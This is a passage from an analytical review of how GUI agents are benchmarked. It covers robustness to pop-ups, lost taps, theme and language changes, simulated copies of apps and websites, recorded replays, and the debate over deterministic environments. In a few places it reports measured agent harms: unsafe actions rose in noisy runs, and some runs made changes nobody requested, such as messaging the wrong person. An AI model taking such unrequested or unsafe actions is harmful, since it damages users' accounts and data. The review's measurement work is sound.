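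| Agent's model | Default | Dark theme | German | Adversarial text | Range over eight versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 81% | 79% | 81% | 78–84% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 69% | 82% | 75% | 69–82% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% | 42% | 23% | 5–43% |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 12% | 2% | 2% | 2–29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 5% | 2% | 10% | 2–23% |

Kimi-VL's success rate over all 15 tasks ranged from 29% to 2%. Ullrich and colleagues emphasise a range of 63% to 4%, which excludes the tasks the model failed in every version.

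UI-TARS, an open model trained to operate interfaces, works only from screenshots. It lost nearly all its successes with the dark theme, but German made no difference. Kimi-VL also receives a text list of the page's elements, and it lost almost all its successes in German. UI-TARS seems to depend mostly on the screenshots and Kimi-VL on the text, though the models differ in many other ways and Kimi-VL also did worse with the dark theme.

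In a separate comparison of two screen resolutions, the dark theme sharply lowered UI-TARS's success rate only at the higher one. At 1920 × 1080, the rate was 69% with the default theme and 6% with the dark theme. At 1280 × 720, the rates were 63% and 61%. Someone who tested only at the higher resolution would conclude that the model can't handle dark themes, when lowering the resolution in the harness would have solved most of the problem.

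For UI-TARS, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, the standard deviation of success across versions was more than twice that within a single version. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, a ratio of two means that about three-quarters of the variance comes from differences between versions, compared with 19% in the earlier calendar example.

The variants in a real A/B test rarely differ as much as an English app and a German one. But real A/B tests often move a button or add a step, which none of the eight versions does deliberately.

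The stronger agents varied much less. GPT-4o's scores had a 6-point range, which is very weak evidence that the versions mattered. If the 10,000 runs were evenly spread, each agent had about 180 runs per version. Given how much GPT-4o's results varied within a task, the best and worst of eight identical versions would differ by about 5 points by chance.

With only 15 tasks, a single task can also move the average by up to 6.7 points. Qwen2.5-VL's average rose from 8% to 14% with long descriptions, and almost all of the gain came from one task, opening a named app, where its success rate rose from 6% to 90%. The average alone would not show that the model also visited apps irrelevant to the task in 40% of runs, up from 3%.

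### When the buttons move

Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, added 24 kinds of disturbance to the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, the phone benchmark that runs on an emulator. They classify each disturbance by the part of the interaction it changes. In an undisturbed step, the agent chooses an action aₜ, which takes the phone from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁, and the agent then sees the new screen. With disturbances, the step becomes:

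sₜ₊₁ ~ T̃(sₜ, φ_A(aₜ)), õₜ₊₁ = φ_S(sₜ₊₁)

Here φ_A changes the agent's action before the phone carries it out, T̃ changes which state comes next, and φ_S changes what the agent sees. The sign ~ means that the next state may be partly random. The published percentages imply that the 116 tasks were divided as follows:

| Part changed | Examples | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees ("state") | Larger text, dark theme, compact display, landscape orientation | 44 |
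| What happens to its action ("action") | Delayed or lost taps, frozen screen, return to the home screen | 28 |
| What comes next ("transition") | Advertisements, consent sheets, permission requests, notifications, update prompts | 44 |

Each task has one fixed disturbance, the same for every agent, and each agent attempts it once per version. The step limit is 20 times what a person needs, so a pop-up that takes a few extra steps should rarely exhaust it. These are the results for six open models from the GUI-Owl family:

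| Model | Clean | Noisy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7% | 43.1% | 24.6 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7% | 41.8% | 22.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8% | 48.3% | 15.5 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9% | 37.1% | 19.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7% | 26.3% | 22.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1% | 29.7% | 13.4 |

All these drops are well above the 6 points that chance could easily produce. Liu and colleagues also report a drop of about 36 points for UI-TARS-1.5, but they took the model's clean score from its developers' paper, so the comparison isn't paired. Some of the drop may come from differences between the two test set-ups.

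After a rotation or a change in display density, the agents often tapped where a button would have been on the normal screen, even though the screenshot showed its new position. When nothing happened, they tapped the same place again, in extreme cases dozens of times. A banner that loads late can also make an agent miss a button, but in that case the screenshot is out of date.

Liu and colleagues conclude that changes to what the agent sees cause the largest and most uniform drops in score, and that changes to its actions cause the smallest. Individual models do not always follow this pattern. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B lost 13.6 points from changes to what it saw, 19.6 from changes to its actions, and 26.1 from interruptions such as pop-ups.

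With 24 disturbances and 116 tasks, each disturbance affects only about five tasks on average. Message notifications lowered the average success rate of the six GUI-Owl models from 73% to 13%, apparently on five tasks. The dark theme caused one of the sharpest drops for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, but GUI-Owl-1.5-8B did better with it.

The design shows that these disturbances lower scores overall, but not which ones are worst. Each disturbance was tested on only a few tasks, so one may look harmful only because its tasks were easy to disrupt. Testing every disturbance on every task would separate the effect of the disturbance from the effect of the task, but would take 2,784 runs per model.

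### Pop-ups, lost taps and delays

MobileBench-OL, the benchmark on Chinese phone apps, has 1,080 tasks, but Wu and colleagues added disturbances to only 310 of them, in 12 popular apps. They used real phones, logged-in accounts and the live apps. At each step, there was a 20% chance of a disturbance. The results imply that each task had only one of the four kinds:

| Disturbance | How the test produces it | Correct response | What another response does |
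|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated action | The phone carries out the action twice | Go back a page | The agent continues from the wrong page |
| Unexecuted action | The test software withholds the action from the phone | Do it again | The agent's plan no longer matches the screen |
| Delay | The agent sees a stored loading page while the phone moves on | Wait | The action lands on a page the agent can't see |
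| Pop-up | The agent sees a stored pop-up while the phone moves on | Tap the close icon | The pop-up stays and the action has no effect |

For example, an agent taps a video and the phone opens it, but the agent sees a loading page. If it taps the same place again, the tap goes through to the hidden video page. When the loading page disappears, the agent may find that it has paused the video or opened another one.

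UI-TARS-1.5 had the highest success rate, which fell from 61.0% to 56.8%. It succeeded in 60% to 61% of tasks with each of the first three disturbances but only 41.6% with pop-ups, so pop-ups seem to account for nearly all of the drop. Each figure is based on about 77 tasks, and each disturbance had its own set of tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. The gap was larger for Mobile-Agent-V2, an agent built on GPT-4o, which succeeded in 41% to 49% of tasks with the other disturbances and 15.6% with pop-ups.

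An agent that sees no change after a tap will often tap again. Liu and colleagues found that these repeated taps hide much of the effect of lost taps. Tapping again doesn't help with a pop-up, where the agent has to recognise the obstacle and hit a small icon.

Agents can also treat a pop-up as part of their task. GUI-Owl-32B was asked to record and save an audio clip, and it succeeded in the clean version. In the noisy version, a security pop-up appeared, and the agent opened the security centre and got stuck in the settings.

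Other agents closed an interruption correctly, then resumed at the wrong step or stopped too early. Liu and colleagues think the interruption disrupts the agent's memory of its goal. They point out that the same agents had solved these tasks in the clean version. But each agent had only one clean run per task, so it might have failed some of those tasks in a second one.

The step limit may account for some of the failures in MobileBench-OL. It is three times the number of steps a person needs in the undisturbed app, and Wu and colleagues didn't raise it for the noisy runs. An agent therefore has 18 steps for a six-step task, whereas AndroidReality's rule would allow 120. For M3A, another agent built on GPT-4o, the share of runs that ended with the task neither completed nor reported as finished rose from 26% to 63%.

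Liu and colleagues also tried to make an agent, GUI-Owl-7B, recover better. Before each action, it had to check whether it was repeating itself, whether its last action had worked, whether something was blocking it, and whether it was still on task. If it found a problem, it received a recovery prompt describing what to fix.

With the checks, the agent failed 50 tasks instead of 60 in the noisy version and 35 instead of 44 in the clean one. The checks made it better at the tasks in general, but disturbances still caused about as many extra failures, 15 compared with 16 before.

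### One model in several harnesses

Four of the agents in MobileBench-OL use GPT-4o, and their results differ greatly:

| Agent built on GPT-4o | Without disturbances | With disturbances | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 30.3% | 27.1% | 3.2 |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 46.5% | 37.4% | 9.0 |
| T3A | 21.6% | 5.8% | 15.8 |
| M3A | 40.7% | 16.5% | 24.2 |

Since the model is the same, most of these differences must come from the harness. It is unclear why M3A's score fell so much. M3A compares the screen before and after every action, which should help it detect a tap that wasn't executed, but it succeeded in only 16.7% of the tasks with unexecuted actions.

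The smaller drops are also hard to interpret because Qwen2.5-VL's score on the undisturbed tasks differed between experiments. Wu and colleagues report a success rate of 31.6% in their main results and 17.1% in an experiment with repeated attempts. That 14.5-point gap is far larger than the 0.6 points the model lost when disturbances were added, so something other than the deliberate disturbances evidently affected its score.

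*RealGUINoise*, by a different group (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested seven agent programs with newer models. Six used GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's computer-use agent used Claude Opus 4.8. The test set had 172 web tasks on saved pages from sites such as Google, Amazon and the BBC, and 35 phone tasks in five open-source apps. The researchers added 42 kinds of disturbance by inserting scripts into the saved pages and changing the apps' source code. People could complete a sample of the noisy tasks within the agents' ten-step limit, so the disturbances didn't make those tasks impossible.

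Each agent attempted every task three times in each version. The score is pass@3 (at least one success in three runs), as judged by GPT-5.5. These four agents all used GPT-5.5 as their model:

| Agent | Tasks | Clean pass@3 | Noisy pass@3 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | Web | 85.6% | 71.4% | 17% |
| WebVoyager's agent | Web | 31.3% | 17.9% | 43% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Phone | 40.0% | 25.7% | 36% |
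| AppAgent | Phone | 40.0% | 8.6% | 79% |

Noise still affected agents that used a stronger model, and the harness again made a large difference. The phone results come from only 35 tasks, though. Each of the two phone agents solved 14 in the clean version, while in the noisy version one solved nine and the other three.

Pass@3 probably understates the effect on a single run, because an agent has three chances to get past the disturbance. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, Self-Operating Computer's scores would correspond to single-run success rates of about 48% and 34%, a relative loss of 28% instead of 17%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true loss may be smaller than 28%.

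Disturbances can also cause harm that a success rate doesn't measure. Anthropic's agent avoided unsafe actions and consequences in 98.6% of clean runs but 78.6% of noisy ones.

*RealGUINoise* also compares the agents' routes by counting the step insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean run into the noisy one. Even when both runs succeeded, the number of edits averaged 81% of the clean run's length. But two clean runs can also take different routes, so this difference can't be attributed to the disturbances without also comparing pairs of clean runs.

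### Which disturbances hurt most?

*RealGUINoise* groups its disturbances by how they affect the agent:

| Kind of disturbance | Relative loss in pass@3 |
|---|---|
| Timing, such as delays and interruptions | 35.3% |
| Misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Controls that behave unexpectedly | 23.1% |
| Appearance and visibility | 16.0% |

This appears to contradict AndroidReality's result, in which changes to what the agent sees did the most consistent damage. The disagreement is partly due to how the two papers categorise disturbances. An incoming call or a notification counts as a timing disturbance in RealGUINoise and as a transition in AndroidReality. RealGUINoise's visual category also includes blurring and washed-out colours, which had almost no effect and don't move the buttons, whereas AndroidReality's compact display and landscape orientation do.

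The two benchmarks give similar results for notifications. In RealGUINoise, incoming calls and notifications that drop down over the app were among the few disturbances that reduced the success rate to zero. That result, too, is probably based on about five tasks per disturbance.

The results suggest that agents cope fairly well when their usual behaviour still works, for example when a page is blurred, or when a tap is lost and they repeat it anyway. They do worse when they have to close something or find a control that has moved. UI-TARS's failure with the dark theme doesn't fit this pattern, since the theme changed only colours. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a disturbance harmless to one model will be harmless to another.

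### Do the rankings change?

In OpenApps, UI-TARS scores 41% and Kimi-VL 21% in the default version, but with the dark theme UI-TARS scores 5% and Kimi-VL 12%. An A/B test of the theme on a live site could therefore determine which agent scores higher. The order of GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet also reverses between the default and German versions, but they differ by only 3 points in each.

MobileBench-OL reports a clearer reversal in ranking. M3A solved 32 more of the 310 tasks than the screenshot-only GPT-4o agent when there were no disturbances, but 33 fewer when disturbances were added.

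In AndroidReality, GUI-Owl-7B rose from third to first among the six GUI-Owl models, but this change could easily be chance. It beat GUI-Owl-1.5-32B by only six tasks out of 116 in the noisy version. By McNemar's test, that lead would be significant only if the two models' results differed on fewer than ten tasks, and even two identical agents would disagree on about 13 at WatchPoint's rate.

The agents with large leads kept them. UI-TARS-1.5 ranked first in MobileBench-OL with and without disturbances, and Self-Operating Computer ranked first in both versions of RealGUINoise. A clean test can therefore identify a clear winner, but it does not reliably rank the agents below it.

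### How closely do the disturbances match live ones?

Most of the disturbances exist on real devices. Ullrich and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with popular fonts, colour palettes and languages. UI-TARS could add items to the to-do list with every choice except Roboto, a very common font. Its success rate with Roboto was 33%, which may mean one success in three attempts.

However, the imitations can behave differently from the originals. A real pop-up often closes when the user presses the back button or taps outside it, while a pop-up in MobileBench-OL responds only to its close icon. Wu and colleagues also include login pages and CAPTCHAs among their pop-ups, which the agent can dismiss in the same way, although closing a CAPTCHA on a live site rarely lets the agent in.

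The criticism of fault injection in *AgentHeal* also applies here. The four paired studies mostly test disturbances that an agent can overcome, so they measure how well it recovers but provide little evidence of how often a live site blocks it.

The disturbance rates are also artificial, because none of the four studies based them on logs of live runs. The drops therefore don't predict live scores. In MobileBench-OL, each step had a 20% chance of a disturbance, and UI-TARS-1.5 took roughly 11 steps per noisy task. About 91% of runs that long would have at least one disturbance, and the average run would have two. In the other three studies, every noisy run used a disturbed or altered version of the app. If only one live run in ten had a disturbance, with the same mix of disturbances, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B would lose about 2.5 points instead of 24.6.

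MobileBench-OL contains some evidence from live apps, since even its clean runs used them. In one of these runs, UI-TARS-1.5 went to "My Pictures" to view dog pictures it had downloaded. An advertisement for cloud storage appeared, and the agent kept missing the close button until it ran out of steps. Wu and colleagues also retested agents on the newest versions of the apps two months after building the benchmark. The updates changed scores by no more than 5%, about as much as the deliberate disturbances had lowered the best agent's score.

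## What is gained and lost by testing in simulated copies of apps?

Testers control everything the agent encounters in a simulated app. They can add a pop-up to a live app too, but they can't stop that app from showing one of its own. A simulated hotel site can list the same hotels at the same prices on every run, and a reset clears any hotels that an earlier agent saved. After the run, a script can check the site's stored data for the reservation.

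*WebArena* (2023) tested agents on self-hosted websites built from open-source software, to avoid CAPTCHAs and unpredictable changes to content and settings. Later projects copy particular commercial products.

### How do developers build and check a copy?

For AppSim-Bench, Feng and colleagues collected everyday requests from 15 volunteers and turned them into 557 tasks in 17 simulated phone apps, nine Chinese and eight English. Developers first list the data that each app's tasks need. The copy of the messaging app WeChat, for example, stores a user's name, picture and status, but not the time of the last login. The developers then specify the app's pages and the routes between them, and a coding agent writes the app from these plans and some screenshots.

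People run each copy of an app and send it back for correction. The copy of Uber Eats needed 23 rounds of correction for its ten pages, which took 2 hours and 22 minutes in all. The errors included wrong quantities in the cart and shops that didn't respond to a tap.

If the task is to send a message, a script checks the chat log. If the task is to answer a question, a program converts the agent's reply into fixed fields, such as a price, and a script compares them with the correct answer. Feng and colleagues checked 3,933 of these conversions by hand and found no errors. For each app, reviewers also tested the scripts on runs that completed the task and runs that deliberately failed it, and the scripts classified every run correctly.

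Seven people compared matching screens from the real apps and the copies. They couldn't decide which was real in 46% of 510 comparisons of single screenshots. When they did choose, they mistook the copy for the real app 19% of the time, or 15% with sequences of screenshots. Random guesses would be wrong half the time, so the copies still look different from the real apps, although the differences may not matter to an agent.

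The copies also leave out pages that no task needs. An agent that opens one sees a notice that the page is under development, which may help it by showing that it has gone the wrong way. Feng and colleagues checked 654 runs by three agents in six of the apps and found 28 (4.3%) that reached such a notice and still succeeded, so the notices could have raised the overall success rate in those runs by at most 4.3 percentage points. The check doesn't measure how often agents fail because they take a route that works in the real app but needs a page the copy lacks.

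Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate of the 19 agents tested, at 50.27%, and all 19 failed the same 159 tasks (28.55%). One of those tasks is to add up the prices of the three most expensive items in a long Amazon cart. The correct total is 3,118.98, and every total the agents reported was too low, which suggests they stopped before reading the whole list. On the live site, a tester would also have to consider whether a price had changed or an item had sold out.

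### Saving and comparing a whole phone

*MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an Android phone inside a web browser, with 12 everyday apps, such as eBay and Spotify, and 16 system apps, such as a clock. It stores the state of the phone and its apps as JSON, a text format for structured data. Public content such as posts and products sits in a separate layer that the agent can't alter, which keeps each saved state small.

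A tester can save this state in the middle of a task, restore it exactly, and start many runs from it. If an agent often fails after a calendar opens, the tester can repeat that part 20 times from the same state, which isn't possible on a live app.

Comparing the state before and after a run also reveals side effects. If an agent sends the right message and then sends another to the wrong person, a check that looks only for the right message would miss the mistake. Across nine agents, between 4.7% and 14.5% of runs changed something that the task hadn't called for. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the lowest rate and Qwen3.6-Plus the highest, though their success rates were fairly similar, at 52.0% and 45.7%.

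The simulator also allows tasks that would be too risky on a real account, such as transferring money or closing the account. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the nine agents overall, succeeded in 67.9% of its runs on 14 such tasks. One server can run 256 simulated phones at once and finish the 256-task test in about six minutes. Building all 28 apps took roughly 60 person-days, and a typical everyday app took three or four.

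### Do results in the simulator carry over to a real phone?

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 160 simulated tasks. Its success rate on the 256 simulated test tasks rose from 9.4% to 22.2%. They then ran the model from before and after training on a real phone with real apps, but only on some of the tasks. They chose these by how often each version had succeeded in four simulated runs:

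| Group | Untrained model | Trained model | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | 0–1 successes | 3–4 successes | 26 |
| Reliable | 3–4 | 3–4 | 21 |
| Worse | 3–4 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Failing | 0–1 | 0–1 | 189 |
| Mixed | Any other combination | | 20 |

The improved, reliable and mixed groups contain 67 tasks. Wu and colleagues dropped eight that they couldn't reproduce on the phone, for example because a task would permanently change an account. On the other 59, training raised the success rate from 33.9% to 76.7% in the simulator and from 32.2% to 72.9% on the phone. The gain on the phone was 95.1% of the gain in the simulator.

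In one run on the phone, the task was to publish a post in a Reddit community that requires a tag on every post. The untrained model tapped the greyed-out "Post" button until it ran out of steps. The trained model added the missing tag and published the post, although this requirement had never come up in training.

The experiment is good evidence that training in a simulator can improve an agent on a real phone. Wu and colleagues present it as an existence proof, not a full comparison. It doesn't validate the whole benchmark, because the 59 tasks are only 23% of the test set and exclude the 189 that both versions mostly failed in the simulator. If a fault in a copied app makes a task impossible, that task will be among the 189, so this comparison can't reveal the fault.

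As a check, Wu and colleagues ran 15 of the 189 tasks on the phone, and both versions failed all of them. With so few tasks, the true success rate across all 189 could still be as high as about 20%. The rest of the comparison is also small, with one phone, two versions of one model, and one attempt per task. The 95% confidence interval for the trained model's 72.9% is about 60% to 83%.

Similar totals can also hide disagreements about individual tasks. The run counts in the paper's comparison of simulated and real run lengths show how often the two agreed. On tasks the trained model completed on the phone, it had succeeded in 136 of 172 simulated runs (79%). On tasks it failed on the phone, it had succeeded in 45 of 64 (70%). The simulator therefore barely predicted which of these tasks the trained model would complete on the phone, partly because the selection had already removed most of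 the tasks that this model failed in the simulator. The simulator predicted the untrained model's results better, with simulated success rates of 58% on tasks it completed on the phone and 23% on tasks it failed there.

The scoring also differed. The agent had to enter its answer in a form in the simulator, but could reply in ordinary text on the phone. On the 12 tasks in the improved group that used the form in the simulator, the untrained model's success rate was 2.1% there and 25.0% on the phone. The model may have found some correct answers in the simulator but failed because it couldn't fill in the form.

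### Twelve wrong verdicts in 118 runs

On the phone, no script could read the apps' stored data, so an AI model, Qwen3.6-Plus, judged the runs. People then reviewed all 118 runs on the 59 tasks and found 12 wrong verdicts (10.2%). The judge had marked eight failed runs as successes and four successful runs as failures. Using GPT-5.4 as the judge instead also produced 12 errors, some of them on different runs.

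The published success rates use the corrected verdicts. With the original verdicts, the untrained model would have scored 37.3% and the trained model 74.6%, a gain of 37.3 points instead of 40.7. The 3.4-point error is small compared with a gain of about 40 points, but it is as large as the median lead that Zeng and colleagues found in papers on improving agents.

A script that reads an app's state avoids this kind of mistake, but its test for success can still be wrong. When Kara and colleagues injected network faults into the REAL benchmark, they chose its AI judge over its fixed check of the site's stored data because they found the judge more accurate.

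### Copies of websites

*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) provides copies of 11 websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail, and 112 tasks to carry out on them. The copies use fixed prices, messages and availability, and a fixed date and time. The agent starts logged in and never meets a CAPTCHA. Each site keeps its data in the browser, and a script compares that data before and after the run. All the expected changes must match exactly, so a correct run can fail if the task's author didn't foresee an acceptable variation. For tasks that ask a question, an AI model judges the agent's answer.

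REAL also lets a tester turn on specific problems. In its copy of Uber, a setting can make the search for a driver fail or take longer, so that every agent faces the same problem. Fault injection on a live site can imitate a broken connection, but it can't easily make the company's booking system run out of drivers.

People given three minutes per task completed 96.4% of the tasks. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41.07%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has since scored 74.7%, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* page. Although the websites are fixed, the two models' scores aren't directly comparable, because the Stanford page covers a different task set, with 233 tasks. AGI Inc, which distributes the benchmark's software, offers two versions of the task set and uses the older one by default.

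### Recreating a redesign

A copy that never changes can't be used to test how an agent copes with changes to a site. Ishmam and Marino's TimeWarp tests this by rebuilding a wiki, a news site and a shop in six styles each. Agents get the same 231 goals and data in every version, so only the design and the steps it requires can change the difficulty. People succeeded about 97% of the time in every version.

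Qwen-3 VL 8B's success rate ranged from 20.4% to 27.8% across versions when it read the pages' code, and from 2.6% to 21.4% when it worked from screenshots with numbered marks, as WebVoyager's agent does. A tester who used only one version could have concluded that the two methods were almost equally good or that reading the code was many times better.

Training on a single version made a text-based agent less adaptable. After Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B on the oldest designs, its success rate on the modern ones (version 5) fell from 18.8% to 9.7%. When they trained it on versions 1 to 5, its success rate on version 6, which was not used in training, rose from 23.0% to 29.7%. Developers who train an agent in one fixed copy of an app therefore risk teaching it that copy's layout, and a test in the same copy wouldn't reveal the problem.

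### Why can't testers just replay a recording?

Recording a real website takes less work than rebuilding it. A program saves every request the browser sends during a visit, along with the site's response. When an agent's browser later sends the same request, the program returns the saved response without contacting the site. The agent sees the real design, but the prices and advertisements can't change. According to Kar and colleagues, *World of Bits* did this for simple tasks in 2017.

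The main difficulty is that a recording contains only the responses to requests made during recording. Suppose the recorder searched for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January and sorted the results by price. An agent that filters by rating first may send a request with no saved response and get an error, even though its route would work on the live site. Recording every route in advance is rarely practical. With 30 arrival dates, ten lengths of stay and eight filters that can each be on or off, a single hotel search has 76,800 combinations.

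*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by testing short tasks, such as choosing a date in a calendar, which scripts inside the page can often carry out without requesting anything new from the server. When the agent needs something the recording lacks, the replay program displays an error. Srivastava and colleagues also note that sites that block robots often can't be recorded at all.

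A repeated visit can fail too, because many requests contain a timestamp or session code that changes every time. Kar and colleagues handle this automatically. An AI agent records a visit, a second visit shows which parts of the requests change, and the software ignores those parts when it looks for a saved response. They kept only the recordings in which an agent could complete its task offline, which left about 15,600.

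These recordings are used to train agents, where filtering out the other tasks does little harm. In a test, the same filter would favour easy tasks and agents that behave like the one that made the recording.

Replay also works poorly for tasks that change something on the server. If the agent adds a room to its basket and opens the basket page, the saved response may still show an empty basket. Kar and colleagues therefore had a coding agent write new websites for such tasks. A replayed page can also behave differently from the original even when nobody departs from the recorded route. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) measured an average difference of 13% in the calls that pages' scripts made to the browser, because a replay can't reproduce live exchanges with a server.

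Recordings work best when the test designer knows which pages the agent may need. *AgentHeal* tests whether an agent that can't open a page will find the same information at a legitimate alternative source. It identified and recorded those sources in advance, so the agent can reach them offline at their original addresses.

### How much variation is left?

A fixed copy of an app removes the differences between environments but leaves the agent's own randomness. In the earlier example of a site with a common calendar and a rarer, harder one, the average of 100 runs in fresh browsers has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. In a copy that has only the common calendar, the standard deviation is 4.0 points, so most of the variation remains.

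The advantage of a simulated copy is that differences between runs come from the agent, so repeated runs measure its reliability directly. Testers still need to repeat runs, because a small gap between agents can be chance. In AppSim-Bench, the top four agents solved 280, 278, 277 and 276 tasks, with the temperature set to 0. If two runs of one agent disagreed on 11.5% of tasks, as two identical configurations did in *WatchPoint*, the difference between their totals would have a standard deviation of eight tasks, so the order of the top four could easily be chance.

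### What does a fixed copy leave out?

In the calendar example, the copy also changes the agent's average success rate, which is 80% in the copy but would be 70% across real visitors. More runs will bring the result closer to 80%, so the copy has replaced noise with environmental bias. A tester could build both calendars and weight the results, but would need to know what share of visitors gets each one.

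Simulated copies leave out some features of live apps, as their developers acknowledge. Wu and colleagues state that MobileGym doesn't capture live recommendations, fraud checks, sudden delays or changes on a company's servers unless someone models them. Each of its apps also covers only the main uses of the original. Feng and colleagues left out personalised feeds, slow networks and pages that fail to load, and the accounts in their copies lack the long, untidy histories of real users. They argue that these factors are largely separate from whether an agent can make the change a task requires.

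That argument holds best for an agent that deals with interruptions easily. In MobileBench-OL, the M3A agent did better than a screenshot-only agent in tests without added disturbances, but worse in tests with them. A simulated copy with no pop-ups or delays would favour M3A, even though the other agent might serve users better on an app full of advertisements.

For many websites, the largest omission in a copy is the barriers to access, such as CAPTCHAs. An agent could complete every booking task in a copy without CAPTCHAs and still be unable to get past the first page of the real site. A high score in a copy is evidence that the agent can operate the interface once it has access.

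Developers can restore some of the missing conditions. REAL already has settings for delays and errors. MobileGym's design allows testers to add pop-ups and changing content, although Wu and colleagues leave that for later work. As with fault injection, testers would still need logs from live apps to set realistic rates for these conditions.

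## When is coping with disturbances part of the agent's job?

A tester who uses a simulated hotel site without pop-ups treats interruptions as measurement error, while one who runs the same task on the live site and counts every failure treats coping with them as part of the agent's job. These tests measure different things, so they can rank two agents in opposite orders even if both testers apply their rules perfectly.

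### Error or skill?

The best argument for removing disturbances is that a comparison needs equal conditions. If a server fails during one agent's run and works during another's, the gap between their scores reflects the server. Feng and colleagues, who built the simulated apps in AppSim-Bench, favor removing disturbances for this reason. Bai and colleagues add that on a changing live site, testers have trouble telling whether an agent failed because it misread the page, because it planned badly, or because the page loaded late.

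The best argument for keeping disturbances in a test is that users meet the same pop-ups and delays. An agent that can't close an advertisement won't book a room on the live site, however well it does on a clean copy. He et al. chose live websites for WebVoyager partly for this reason. Rabanser et al. argue that a single run in a fixed environment gives no indication of whether the agent would succeed at the same task tomorrow, after a company has moved its database or changed a data format.

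Yet Rabanser and colleagues don't want uncontrolled noise in the score either. They want testers to vary the environment deliberately, for example by renaming fields, reordering results or causing faults at a chosen rate, and to run each task several times. They also leave availability (the share of time a service is up) out of their measures, because it depends on infrastructure, not the agent's behaviour. Both sides could therefore agree that a server outage shouldn't decide a comparison between models, but they would still disagree about whether an agent that does well only on stable sites deserves a high score.

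### Do small failures ruin long tasks?

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, would rather change the websites. They work at Alibaba Group, which runs online marketplaces, and argue that agents need deterministic environments. They define these by four conditions:

- The same query gives consistent results.
- The ranking follows relevance to the request.
- The agent can check each item against an independent record.
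- The response arrives within a stated time.

People tolerate shuffled search results and stale prices, but Ding and Wang argue that agents on long tasks can't, because small failures compound. If each of *k* steps succeeds with probability δ, the whole task succeeds with probability δᵏ. In their example, an agent finds suppliers, compares them, asks about customisation, negotiates, pays and checks delivery. If each of the six steps works 90% of the time, the agent completes only 53% of its purchases. By the same formula, a 30-step task with a 98% success rate per step would succeed about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰).

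That figure depends on two assumptions: steps fail independently, and one failure ends the task.

On live sites, failures often cluster, since a site that blocks a session usually blocks all of it. Suppose 90% of sessions have no failures, and each step in the other 10% succeeds 80% of the time. The average step succeeds 98% of the time, but about 90% of 30-step tasks succeed, compared with 55% if failures were independent. Ding and Wang acknowledge this effect, but point out that success still falls towards zero as tasks get longer unless some sessions are free of failures. This makes little difference at 30 steps. If steps in the good sessions failed 0.1% of the time and the overall average stayed the same, about 87% of tasks would succeed.

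The second assumption is easier to test. When no actions failed, the students in Bai and colleagues' study needed seven steps on average. With 35% of actions failing, the formula predicts that they would complete about 0.65⁷, or 5%, of the tasks, but they recovered and completed every task.

Agents recover less reliably. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared two agents' runs with routes people took, and found that the agents recovered from 36% and 31% of their deviations. An agent that recovered from 36% of failures in the 30-step example would succeed 68% of the time. That estimate is rough, because leaving the human route isn't always a mistake.

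Whether recovery is possible depends on the task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed a coding agent's runs up to successive points, applied a known repair at each, and checked whether the task could still succeed. Only 7.6% of the coding runs were recoverable, compared with 87.4% in a similar test on telecom tasks. The coding figure is uncertain because two interpretations of the repair gave very different results.

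Ding and Wang reply that retries use up a limited budget of time, money and requests. By their formula, allowing two attempts at every step would raise the success rate in the 30-step example from 55% to 99%. But if the total number of attempts is fixed, a longer task leaves fewer for each step.

Their formula divides the budget evenly in advance, whereas an agent needs another attempt only after a failure. Suppose it can use a few spare attempts wherever they are needed in a 30-step task:

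| Spare attempts in the whole run | Success if 2% of attempts fail | Success if 10% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 4% |
| 1 | 87% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 37% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 58% |

Three spare attempts are almost enough on the first site but not on the second, so the budget argument is strongest for very unreliable sites. It also applies to lasting obstacles such as login walls. The agent also has to respond sensibly to the failure. In Kara and colleagues' WebVoyager test, GPT-4o seldom did so after network errors until they told it to refresh the page.

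Ding and Wang's argument is stronger when an error goes unnoticed. They count a wrong response as a failure even if it looks normal. For example, an agent has no reason to repeat a search that shows yesterday's price.

They also claim that improving the environment brings exponential gains on long tasks, while improving the agent brings linear gains at best. The formula doesn't support this contrast. Halving the site's failure rate from 2% to 1% raises the success rate on 30 steps from 55% to 74%, and having the agent recover from half of the failures has the same effect.

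Ding and Wang say they would retract their position if deployed agents completed more than 90% of tasks with at least eight steps on the interfaces that major business platforms offer today. An agent built on GPT-5.4 has completed 93.4% of its WebVoyager tasks, but many of those tasks probably have fewer than eight steps, since a simple agent that made one Google search solved about half of a sample of them.

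The proposed redesign would give agents a stable interface and keep the personalised one for people. Until sites offer that, testers have to decide which failures on ordinary pages to count against the agent.

### Would a competent person have got through?

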